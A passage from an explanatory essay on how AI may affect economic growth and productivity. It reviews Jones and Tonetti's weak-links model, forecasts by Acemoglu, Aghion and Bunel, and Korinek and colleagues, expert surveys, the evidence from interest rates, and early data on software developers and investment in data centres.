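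Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to see how much the answers vary. They also tested what happens if the true automation rate is half of ChatGPT's estimate. The smallest lead that machines could have had over people then falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the finding about past growth mostly disappears. The finding is less sensitive to σ. At σ = 0.1, the loss from freezing automation is still at least 57%, and at σ = 0.5 it is more than 100%, meaning that productivity would have fallen.

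### Two simulations of the future

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add the idea loop to the model, so that new ideas improve machines until the machines can take over more tasks. One simulation assumes that machines keep improving at their historical pace, and the other assumes that all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have. The results below are from the March 2026 draft.

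| | AI continues past patterns | The whole economy behaves like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

Each simulation has three versions. In one, machines eventually do everything. In another, 3% of tasks always need people, so growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year. In the third, the human share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. In the simulation where AI continues past patterns, the three versions look the same for the next 75 years, so whether machines ever do the last few tasks makes no practical difference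 to growth this century.

The fast simulation begins with growth at twice the actual US rate, so its dates are only illustrative. Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect reality to be a mixture of them.

Whether growth eventually explodes in the middle version depends on how strongly growth feeds on itself. They measure this with a number called Φ, which is roughly:

Φ ≈ (yearly improvement of people + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / yearly output growth

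When Φ is above one, growth explodes even if the population stops growing, while below one growth settles at a constant rate. If past patterns continue, the formula for Φ gives (0.5% + 1.7%/0.7)/3%, or about 0.98, and the full model gives 0.95. In the computer-industry simulation, Φ is about two.

An automation rate of 1.8% instead of 1.7% would push the first figure above one. ChatGPT's ratings can't be accurate to a tenth of a percentage point, so we can't tell from the model whether a continuation of past trends would lead to explosive growth. Its results for the next few decades are less sensitive to such errors, because growth changes slowly whether Φ is slightly above or slightly below one.

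The numbers have changed between drafts. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti found that freezing automation in 1950 would have removed essentially all TFP growth. Their projected income for 2060 was 19% above trend, and Φ was above one. They warned that the results would probably change and called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their work. According to the summary of their February talk in Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), automation explains "around half" of past economic growth, which is a broader quantity than TFP growth.

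In Jones's newest results, from slides dated May 2026, income in 2060 is 15% above trend if past patterns continue, and growth rates are about 0.1 percentage points higher than in the March draft. Growth has been revised up by more in the fast simulation, where it now reaches 13% by 2040. In every draft, a continuation of past patterns puts income in 2060 less than 20% above trend.

### Could AI remove the weak links?

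Critics of the model mostly accept that weak links limit growth, but doubt they will last as long as in the past. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, a reply to the January draft, Coey (2026) objects that the model uses a single stock of ideas to raise productivity at every task, whereas a company would aim its research at whatever holds up the rest of its work, because it has most to gain from automating that.

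But firms have always had this incentive to replace their most expensive labour, and Jones and Tonetti assume that, on average, firms automate costly tasks first. The historical automation rate already includes the results of those efforts. Coey's objection has force if AI makes research aimed at bottlenecks more successful than it used to be.

Coey also objects that the model treats AI research like any other research. AI that improves itself could advance much faster than the general stock of ideas grows. AI might also change how science works by helping researchers combine earlier findings and choose better experiments, but the model ties research productivity to past patterns. The computer-industry simulation allows for faster progress in machines, but not for a separate feedback loop in which AI improves itself.

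His proposal with the largest potential effect is to add digital workers to the model. Companies could accumulate these workers as they do machines, and AI already seems to be becoming something like a digital worker in software engineering. But in Jones and Tonetti's equations, a machine can already replace a person completely at any task it can do, so the disagreement is about which tasks AI will be able to do. The range of tasks matters because adding digital programmers would do little to help an economy that is short of electricians.

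A subtler problem is that the model assigns each task to either a machine or a person, never both. If AI helps people with the tasks it can't take over, those tasks hold back output less than the model implies. Coey has not built a model with any of these changes and acknowledges that suggesting them is much easier than modeling them.

The blog Bayesian Investor forecasts that robots will do general physical labour as well as a typical person by about the end of this decade, and that the economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040. On this view, σ stops mattering once the remaining weak links are no longer human. Energy might still limit growth, but its supply can grow much faster than the supply of workers.

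Jones and Tonetti list work that seems likely to need people for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any of these tasks that growth requires. Bayesian Investor also thinks Jones's model would produce the same fast growth with these assumptions, so they disagree mainly about robots.

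The blog is right that the historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from current AI. But its case for robots extends a trend in cognitive tasks to physical ones, and only a few robotics results support that step. Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car. People still do most of the driving more than 20 years after DARPA, the US defence research agency, held its 2005 race for driverless vehicles.

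### New technologies spread slowly

AI may be able to do a job for years before most employers use it. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) said AI would very likely face the same kind of delay as electricity and computers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor likewise argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI's economic effects will take decades, because people and institutions adapt slowly even when the technology improves quickly.

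Slow diffusion might also weaken the idea loop. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a US think tank, starts from the puzzle that productivity growth remained weak even though the share of inventors in the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020. It cites a study by Teresa Fort and colleagues that uses more than four decades of data on companies' research, patents and growth to dispute the usual explanation that ideas are getting harder to find.

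Fort and colleagues found that research spending produces at least as many ideas as before, and that ideas still help the firms that have them grow. Growth slowed because of trends that affected all firms, whether or not they had new ideas. EIG suggests that one such trend is that ideas spread more slowly from leading firms to the rest. If so, millions of AI researchers would add to the ideas that the economy already fails to use. However, Fort and colleagues didn't identify the cause, and EIG lists other possible causes, including slower workforce growth and lobbying by large companies.

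The best counterargument is that AI spreads more easily than earlier technologies. Jones notes in the same talk that a company can invent an algorithm once and soon offer it to billions of people. A reader commenting on EIG's essay adds that copying an AI system's weights, the numbers that store its training, also copies everything it has learned. Electric motors, by contrast, had to be built one at a time, and each new worker has to learn a trade from the beginning.

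Copying doesn't remove every delay. Banks still have to change their procedures, drugs still have to go through clinical trials, and factories still have to build robots. These delays could postpone the transformation without necessarily making it smaller. Jones himself thinks that AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, even if the changes take 30 years instead of five.

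### Someone has to check the work

In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026) argues that AI has a bottleneck that computers largely avoided. AI can make plausible errors, so someone with expert knowledge has to check its work. Frey points out that a spreadsheet might contain bad data but did not invent arithmetic, and that a search engine did not make up sources. He calls the time spent checking AI's work a "verification tax". The net gain is the time AI saves in producing a draft minus the time people spend checking it.

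Frey's example is a court filing by Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York law firm, that contained citations AI had made up. The firm's reviewers missed them, and the opposing lawyers found them. He expects the problem to grow as AI systems move money or change code by themselves, because their mistakes will then do more damage. Firms could make it worse by hiring fewer junior lawyers and analysts, since junior staff later become experienced enough to check the AI's work.

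AI saves little time when its work takes long to check. Suppose a report takes a person eight hours to write, and AI drafts it instantly. If checking the draft takes two hours, the person can finish four times as many reports. If checking takes seven hours, output rises by only 14%, and if it takes more than eight, using AI slows the person down. Frey cites a trial in which experienced programmers took about 19% longer with AI, but they were using tools from early 2025.

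AI's work can also become easier to check. Programmers can run automatic tests, and Frey agrees that AI speeds up work where errors do little harm and results are easy to test. Human work contains mistakes too, so firms already pay for reviewers, and a reviewer can check just a sample once a system has proved reliable. This argument is weakest in fields such as law and medicine, where a rare error can do serious harm and someone has to take responsibility for it. Frey proposes better ways to verify AI's work, such as records of where each claim came from and clear professional standards, but he expects these to develop much more slowly than AI itself.

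### What will people want to buy?

Most economic studies of AI focus on how much more people could produce. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle asks what the extra output would be for. She argues that economic value comes from meeting people's needs, and that growth comes from needs that are still unmet. Once a technology has solved a problem cheaply, people spend their money elsewhere.

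Coyle expects AI's share of the economy to shrink as it becomes cheap, as happened with printing and electric light, while people spend relatively more on trust, relationships and things made by hand. Before Gutenberg, scribes produced perhaps 50,000 manuscripts a year across Europe. Within 50 years of his first press, printers were producing millions of books a year. Between the mid-nineteenth and late twentieth centuries, the work needed to pay for an hour of good reading light fell from three hours to under half a second. Yet printing is now 0.5% of the British economy and electricity generation about 2%.

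But a technology that accounts for a small share of spending can still contribute a lot to output. In the weak-links model with σ = 0.5, unlimited free electricity would add about 2% to output today, while losing electricity would reduce output to zero. The share is low because electricity has already become cheap. Coyle, too, calls such technologies fundamental even though they no longer drive growth. To estimate AI's effect, we need to know how much people now spend on the work it will take over, which could be a large part of national income.

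Her argument applies best to a later stage, when machines can do almost everything but people still want some things from other people. Jones gives the example of chess, which is more popular than ever even though a phone can beat Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player. If people spend most of their income on human company, teaching and performance, growth will depend on how much better people can get at providing them. In the simulations of this case, some tasks always need people, and growth slows only after machines have made nearly everything else cheap.

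## How large a gain do forecasters expect?

Two of the best-known forecasts of AI's effect on productivity use the same formula but differ by a factor of ten. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points to annual TFP growth over ten years. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, also writing in 2024, expected about 0.7 points. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the numbers used in each paper.

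### One formula, two answers

If a task takes up 1% of all spending and becomes 30% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 0.3% fewer resources. Adding up such savings across tasks gives the rise in TFP:

TFP gain = share of tasks AI can affect × share of those worth automating × cost saving × labour share

The labour share is there because AI saves labour in this calculation, and wages are only part of what production costs.

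| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those that firms can profitably automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour share, adjusted for exposure to AI | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

Acemoglu estimates that AI can affect a fifth of tasks, but that firms will find it profitable in only 23% of those, or 4.6% of the economy. A 27% saving on labour costs in those tasks gives 1.24%, and multiplying by the labour share gives a total gain of 0.66% over ten years, or 0.07 points a year. Aghion and Bunel assume that AI can affect 60% of tasks and that using it is profitable in half of those, or 30%. A 40% saving then gives 12%, and multiplying by the labour share gives 6.8%, or 0.68 points a year. Most of this tenfold gap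 comes from multiplying together moderate differences in the share of tasks affected, the share of those where AI is profitable, and the size of the saving.

AI can now do more than Acemoglu's first input assumed. His 20% came from ratings of what language models of GPT-4's generation could do. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure of the tasks for which people already rely on Anthropic's Claude at work. By late 2025 these tasks made up 14% of all work, even though the measure gives assistive use half weight and ignores tasks with little use. Use of one company's product had therefore come close to what Acemoglu thought possible for AI in general. Models' capabilities have advanced much further, as OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 showed.

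His 27% cost saving also looks low, though less so. He got it by averaging the results of two early experiments, one with customer-service agents and one with people doing writing tasks. A 27% saving means the same money buys 37% more work. Korinek and colleagues estimate the gain in mid-2026 at 35% to 57%.

But we can't tell from better models alone how much work firms will find worth automating. Acemoglu's 23% was a rough guess, since he took it from a study of computer vision, a different kind of AI. If we keep his 23% but use Aghion and Bunel's figures for affected tasks and cost savings, the gain rises from 0.66% to 3% over ten years, or about 0.3 points a year. Nearly all of the remaining gap between the two estimates comes from different assumptions about adoption.

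The formula also treats AI as a one-off saving. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) compare this kind of gain to the light bulb, which raised productivity while workplaces were installing it and then stopped adding to growth. The electric dynamo did more, because it led factories to reorganise, and the microscope made research more productive. Baily and colleagues find that generative AI has features of both. If they are right, both 2024 forecasts leave out part of the gain, because the formula has no term for new products or faster research.

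### Anthropic's three scenarios

In a paper for Anthropic's research institute, Korinek and colleagues extend the same formula to 2030 with three sets of assumptions. The modest set gives a gain close to Acemoglu's forecast, and the extreme set gives one far above Aghion and Bunel's.

| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
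| Share of that work done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where people use it | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | – | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Without AI, the economy in the model grows at 2% a year. For the substantial scenario, the formula multiplies a labour share of 0.6 by 0.30, 0.40 and 0.45 (the 57% productivity gain expressed as a logarithm), which gives a TFP gain of about 3%. GDP rises by more than TFP because firms that automate work also buy machines to do it. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock ends up 56% larger than it would have been without AI. The size of this increase depends on how readily investors supply capital. If the supply is much less responsive,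 the GDP gain falls from 32% to 21%, and if it is unlimited at today's return, the gain rises to 43%.

The 15.4% growth rate covers only the twelve months to January 2030. From mid-2026 to January 2030, GDP in the extreme scenario rises by 40%, or about 10% a year. Much of this growth comes from AI spreading to more work. The model limits AI to cognitive jobs, which employ 62% of workers, so growth would have to slow as AI use approached that limit, unless the gains per task kept increasing or robots took over physical work.

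Korinek and colleagues leave out robots and most of the feedback from AI to research. In their extreme scenario, faster research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6%, which they regard as a likely lower bound. The model also leaves out recessions, financial crises and catastrophes, which could reduce the gains. The researchers assign no probabilities to their three scenarios and say none can be ruled out today.

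Anthropic has an interest in the subject because it sells AI and benefits when businesses expect a lot from it. The data on which tasks AI affects also came from its own product. But the equations are public, and anyone can change the assumptions with an online tool. The scenarios would also make poor advertising, since nearly one in five cognitive workers is out of work in the extreme one. A greater danger than bias is that readers will mistake the middle scenario for a forecast because it is in the middle.

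In 1999, the fastest year of the dot-com boom, growth was 4.7%, a little below the substantial scenario. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* likens the modest scenario to the effect of the internet. The internet's effect may have been larger, since Coyle notes that broadband added about one percentage point to US growth in the late 1990s, more than twice what AI adds in the modest scenario. When Jones and Tonetti extended past patterns of automation, income was only 15% above trend in 2060. The extreme scenario has more than twice that gain by 2030.

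### The White House's range

*The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the White House's 2026 Economic Report, collects earlier estimates of how much AI will raise the level of GDP, usually after ten years. They range from about 1% to 45%. Acemoglu estimates 0.9% to 1.6%, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimates 1.5%. Goldman Sachs estimates 7%. The highest estimates, 20% to 45%, come from a paper by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, who assume that AI affects every sector to some degree.

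A gain of 1% over ten years would add about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth, and a gain of 45% would add about 3.8. Even the highest of these estimates would therefore raise American growth only to about 6% a year. For comparison, information technology's total contribution is about 14% of GDP, according to the chapter.

The chapter also cites a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson, in which output grows by 45% *a year* once machines can do every human task. This figure is unrelated to the 45% in the other estimates, which is a total over a decade. The White House economists acknowledge that such AI would lead to explosive growth but treat it as outside the chapter's scope.

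They also argue that the data already seem to rule out the lowest estimates, because AI-related investment raised GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. But this doesn't rule out Acemoglu's forecast, which is about productivity, because spending on data centres counts towards GDP even if it never makes anyone more productive. Their chapter also argues for the administration's AI policy, which gives them a reason to prefer large numbers.

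The same forecast can look larger or smaller depending on which figure a summary quotes. Goldman Sachs's estimate is often given as a 7% gain in world GDP over a decade. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) instead lists it as 1.5 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year, which would add up to about 16% over the same period.

### What economists and AI researchers say when asked

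*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed survey, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents gave their overall growth forecasts and their forecasts for a rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The table shows median forecasts of annual US GDP growth, averaged over 2025–2029 and 2045–2049.

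| Group | Late 2020s | Late 2040s | Late 2020s, rapid AI | Late 2040s, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| 52 AI industry and policy experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| 38 forecasters with proven records | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| 401 members of the public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Most government and private forecasts put growth in the late 2020s at around 2%, and all four groups expect a little more than that. Even if AI advances rapidly and machines outperform people at most work, the economists expect growth of only 3.5% in the 2040s, less than the United States averaged between 1951 and 1973. Their most common reason was that new technologies take a long time to spread. They also mentioned ageing, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

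There is a good deal of uncertainty around the median forecasts. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full probability estimates for the 2040s under rapid AI, growth had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding 8.4%. Forecasters also disagreed more within each group than between groups. Karger and colleagues found that, for the long run, experts disagree more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI will improve. Cunningham has argued that forecasters differ mainly over the speed of improvement.

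Only a small fraction of the experts invited completed the survey, which took about eight hours, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited. Adjusting for these differences hardly changed the results. Timing is a bigger problem for some answers. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance before most of the advances of 2026. Their forecasts for a world with rapid AI are less outdated, because they already assume that scenario's capabilities.

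Other surveys from 2026 asked narrower questions:

- Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity at their own firms by 1.4% over three years, or about half a point a year.
- Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do by 2030 and how widely people would use it, then ran the answers through their model. The median result was growth of 5.3% a year, but only 3,259 people answered every question needed. About 30% of respondents thought AI would save no time at all on tasks suited to it.
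- The Financial Times asked 94 economists in Asia, Europe and the United States. 冷眸 (2026), in *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美*, reports that 54% expected many or nearly all of the G20 economies to make significant gains within ten years. That tells us how widely they expect the gains to spread, but not how large the gains will be.

Prominent people in the AI industry expect far more. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on growth of 10–15% a year, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner on 30% or more. Moll and Imas, both economists, think AI's abilities are already exploding but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline and have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

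Moll and Imas advise people to ask themselves how much richer they expect to be before working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in 15 years, for example, takes growth of only 4.7% a year. They suspect that AI insiders extrapolate from their own workplaces to the rest of the economy.

They also argue that growth will reach double digits only if automation spreads quickly through the whole economy and through research, people keep spending on what machines make, and cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain. These conditions may be too strict for a short burst of growth. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, growth passes 10% without robots and with almost no help from faster research. But that scenario requires the share of work done with AI to rise from 1.4% to 30% in three and a half years.

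### What interest rates suggest

Surveys record what people say, while financial markets show what they do with their money. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed using interest rates to find out whether investors expect transformative AI, first in a forum post and then in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save now, and neither does someone who expects to be dead. If many people held either belief, borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract savings. A simple version of the standard equation is:

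real interest rate ≈ ρ + γ × growth + p

The real rate is the interest rate after inflation, ρ measures impatience, and growth is the expected yearly growth of consumption. The risk aversion coefficient, γ, measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and p is the yearly risk of extinction. With ρ = 1% and γ = 1, ordinary growth of 2% implies a real rate of 3%. If investors were confident of 10% growth, the rate would be 11%. If they expected ordinary growth but a 5% yearly risk of extinction, it would be 8%. We therefore can't tell from a high rate alone whether investors expect a boom or a disaster.

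When Chow and colleagues first applied the test, real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within those decades or markets were badly wrong about it. Rates have since risen. In August, Robertson (2026) reported in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* that real borrowing costs in major economies were at their highest in more than a decade. Chinn (2026) showed in *Is It Real?* that most of the rise in ten-year American yields since February came from higher real rates rather than higher expected inflation. The ten-year real yield reached 2.92% on 16 November, according to *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (EconoTimes, 2026).

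A rate of 2.92% is still close to the example's rate for ordinary growth and far below 11%. Investors may give some weight to faster growth, but they are clearly not confident of explosive growth within ten years.

Even the recent rise in interest rates may have little to do with expected growth. AI companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres while governments borrow to cover deficits, and both push rates up. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames the deficits. If the AI boom had been holding long-term yields up, they should have fallen when AI shares dropped sharply in early November, but they hardly moved. One week is weak evidence, though, and the investors selling shares were worried about rules for data centres, which need not change anyone's view of growth over a decade. 金融界's *AI抛售风暴之下，市场交易逻辑从抗通胀转向防经济放缓* (2026) attributes part of November's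 movement in bond markets to expectations of tighter central bank policy in the United States and Britain.

The theory behind the test is also open to doubt. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can bring new goods as well as more of the old ones, and someone who expected a treatment for ageing might save more to afford it. People might also save more because they fear for their wages.

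Two papers by the economist Caleb Maresca show how much depends on such details. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that wealthier people will control more of the future AI workforce, so people race to accumulate wealth and interest rates rise to 10–16% before the technology arrives. In the second paper, which Blockworks describes, the rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. If rapid growth can accompany rates near zero or as high as 16%, a normal rate is only weak evidence that investors expect normal growth.

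### Three different questions

Many of these forecasts don't contradict one another, because they assume different kinds of AI.

| Question | Forecast | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What will tools like those of 2024 add as firms adopt them? | Acemoglu | 0.07 points of TFP growth a year |
| | Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 points of TFP growth a year |
| What will improving tools do by 2030? | Korinek and colleagues | GDP growth of 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% |
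| | Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | GDP growth of 2.5% |
| What if AI can do most or all work? | The same economists, rapid scenario | GDP growth of 3.3%, later 3.5% |
| | Hanson | GDP growth of 45% |

Acemoglu and Hanson could both be right, but the surveyed economists' forecasts are much harder to reconcile with Hanson's model. They differ partly because the rapid scenario covers most tasks but not all, and the remaining few could be weak links that greatly limit the gain. The scenario also describes only what AI can do, whereas in Hanson's model machines are already doing the work. The rest of the difference depends on how long firms, regulators and customers would take to hand that work over. Early figures won't settle this, because Anthropic's three scenarios hardly differ until after 2027.

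## What has AI done to productivity so far?

Programmers provide the best evidence of how AI affects people's output, because they adopted it early and their tools record most of what they do. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed changes to the company's code) each engineer completed per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at the company and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

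The company reached its target in the tenth month, when average output had risen 109%, from 21 pull requests per developer a month to 44. Other changes at the company may have caused some of this increase, so he and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they first used AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose AI use had stayed the same. This more cautious method gives a gain of 46%. They can't tell where AI's true effect lies between 46% and 109%.

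Output rose by only about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept rising with use. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, though productive people may simply use AI more. AI also raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. That fits the trial Frey cites, in which AI slowed experienced programmers working on mature projects.

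The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, doubling the number of pull requests per reviewer. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on in writing fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the checking. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is reassuring, but this measure would miss many kinds of defect. He and colleagues regard their result as an upper bound for the industry, because this company was keen on AI and did not limit spending on it.

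### From code to finished software

Developers can complete more pull requests without customers getting more or better software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked work beyond the pull request, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each new AI user with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: programs that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

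| What they counted | Output with AI, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues found that coding activity, measured in commits, was up by 180%, but releases were up by only 30%. They attribute the difference to weak links, because people still have to review the code and manage releases. Their results imply an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assumed for the whole economy.

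The gain shrinks again when the software reaches its users. Demirer and colleagues checked four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found more new apps since mid-2025, especially in Apple's store. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and the data don't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where some of the largest gains could be.

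In the research that Demirer and colleagues review, most experiments in other kinds of work, such as customer support, law and consulting, find that AI raises productivity by 15% to 50%. Most of these experiments used early chatbots, so they probably understate what current models can do. They also measure single tasks, and the software results suggest that gains in finished work will be smaller.

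### Most firms use AI little or not at all

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. The overall share was 17% in March, according to Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*. The consultancy McKinsey had found a share of 88% a few months earlier. Its sample contains many large corporations, while the Census Bureau surveys 200,000 firms that represent the whole economy, nearly all of them small or medium-sized.

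Even in McKinsey's sample, only 37% of companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit, a share that had not grown (*The state of AI in 2026*, published in August). Profit is an imperfect measure of productivity, because a company may have to pass its savings on to customers if its rivals have cut their costs too. But executives may also overestimate what AI does for them. Fortune (2026) describes Federal Reserve research in which executives perceived larger productivity gains than the researchers could find in measures such as revenue. The Fed attributed the difference to a delay in the extra output.

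Workers also use AI for only a small share of their work. Gallup found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it daily. Korinek and colleagues estimate that people did 1.4% of all work with AI in mid-2026, and that AI made them 35% to 57% more productive at that work. Their formula implies that AI had raised TFP by a total of 0.25% to 0.4%, or about a tenth of a percentage point a year since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

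National statistics can't reliably detect an effect that small. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that output per hour had grown 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, then raised the figure to 2.4% in *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That 0.3-point revision was about three times the yearly effect that current use of AI would imply.

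### What building data centres adds

AI's clearest effect on national output so far comes from the money companies spend on it. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts American investment in data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that such investment will average 3.6% of GDP a year between 2025 and 2032. That would be larger, relative to the economy, than the American investment booms in canals, railways, electrification, highways or telecommunications.

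Furman used the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. About three quarters of the extra spending went on imports, mostly computer equipment, which count towards the output of the countries that make them. The rest was about 0.3% of GDP, which matches the model's estimate of the boom's total effect.

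Rising share prices roughly double the effect of the data centres. Seven companies account for about two fifths of the rise in American share values since ChatGPT's release, and richer shareholders spend more. Together, the data centres and the share prices have raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. The true figures may be higher, because Furman warns in *What If?*, a companion page, that the Fed's model tends to show small responses, partly because its assumptions can understate effects.

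This boost would reverse if the spending stopped and the share-price gains disappeared. In the model, growth would then be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. The boom also puts upward pressure on interest rates, and other private investment has fallen from 16.8% of GDP to 16.1% since 2023–24. The boom has raised the prices of memory chips and other inputs enough to push up overall inflation, according to a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026).

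Furman's estimates leave out any productivity gains from AI. He believes that these have begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

### What using AI adds

American workers' productivity has grown faster since 2023. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026) compares recent growth with growth in two earlier periods, including the boom that followed the spread of computers and the internet.

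| Period | Growth in output per hour | TFP growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | 3.3% a year | 2.0% a year |
| 2005–2022 | 1.5% a year | 0.5% a year |
| 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% a year | 0.7% a year |

Growth in output per hour has risen by one percentage point, but only a fifth of that rise comes from total factor productivity. Most of the rest comes from firms giving their workers more equipment and using existing resources more intensively. Data centres count as equipment, so part of the rise could come from the boom in building them.

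Measures of TFP can mislead when firms are unusually busy. If a factory adds a night shift, it gets more output from the same machines without any better methods. The San Francisco Fed therefore publishes a version of TFP that adjusts for how hard people work and how many hours machines run. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, ordinary TFP rose by 1.1%, but the adjusted measure fell by 0.42%, according to the bank's *Total Factor Productivity* page. In the first half of 2026, the adjusted measure fell at an annual rate of more than 2%. Technology probably didn't get worse, since quarterly estimates are noisy and statisticians often revise them. But these figures show no sign of a surge from AI.

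Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. But a single quarter means little. Growth has averaged 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, almost the same as the 2.2% average since 1947.

Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far. They attribute the recent pickup mostly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They finished most of their analysis in June 2026, so it covers little of this year's progress in AI.

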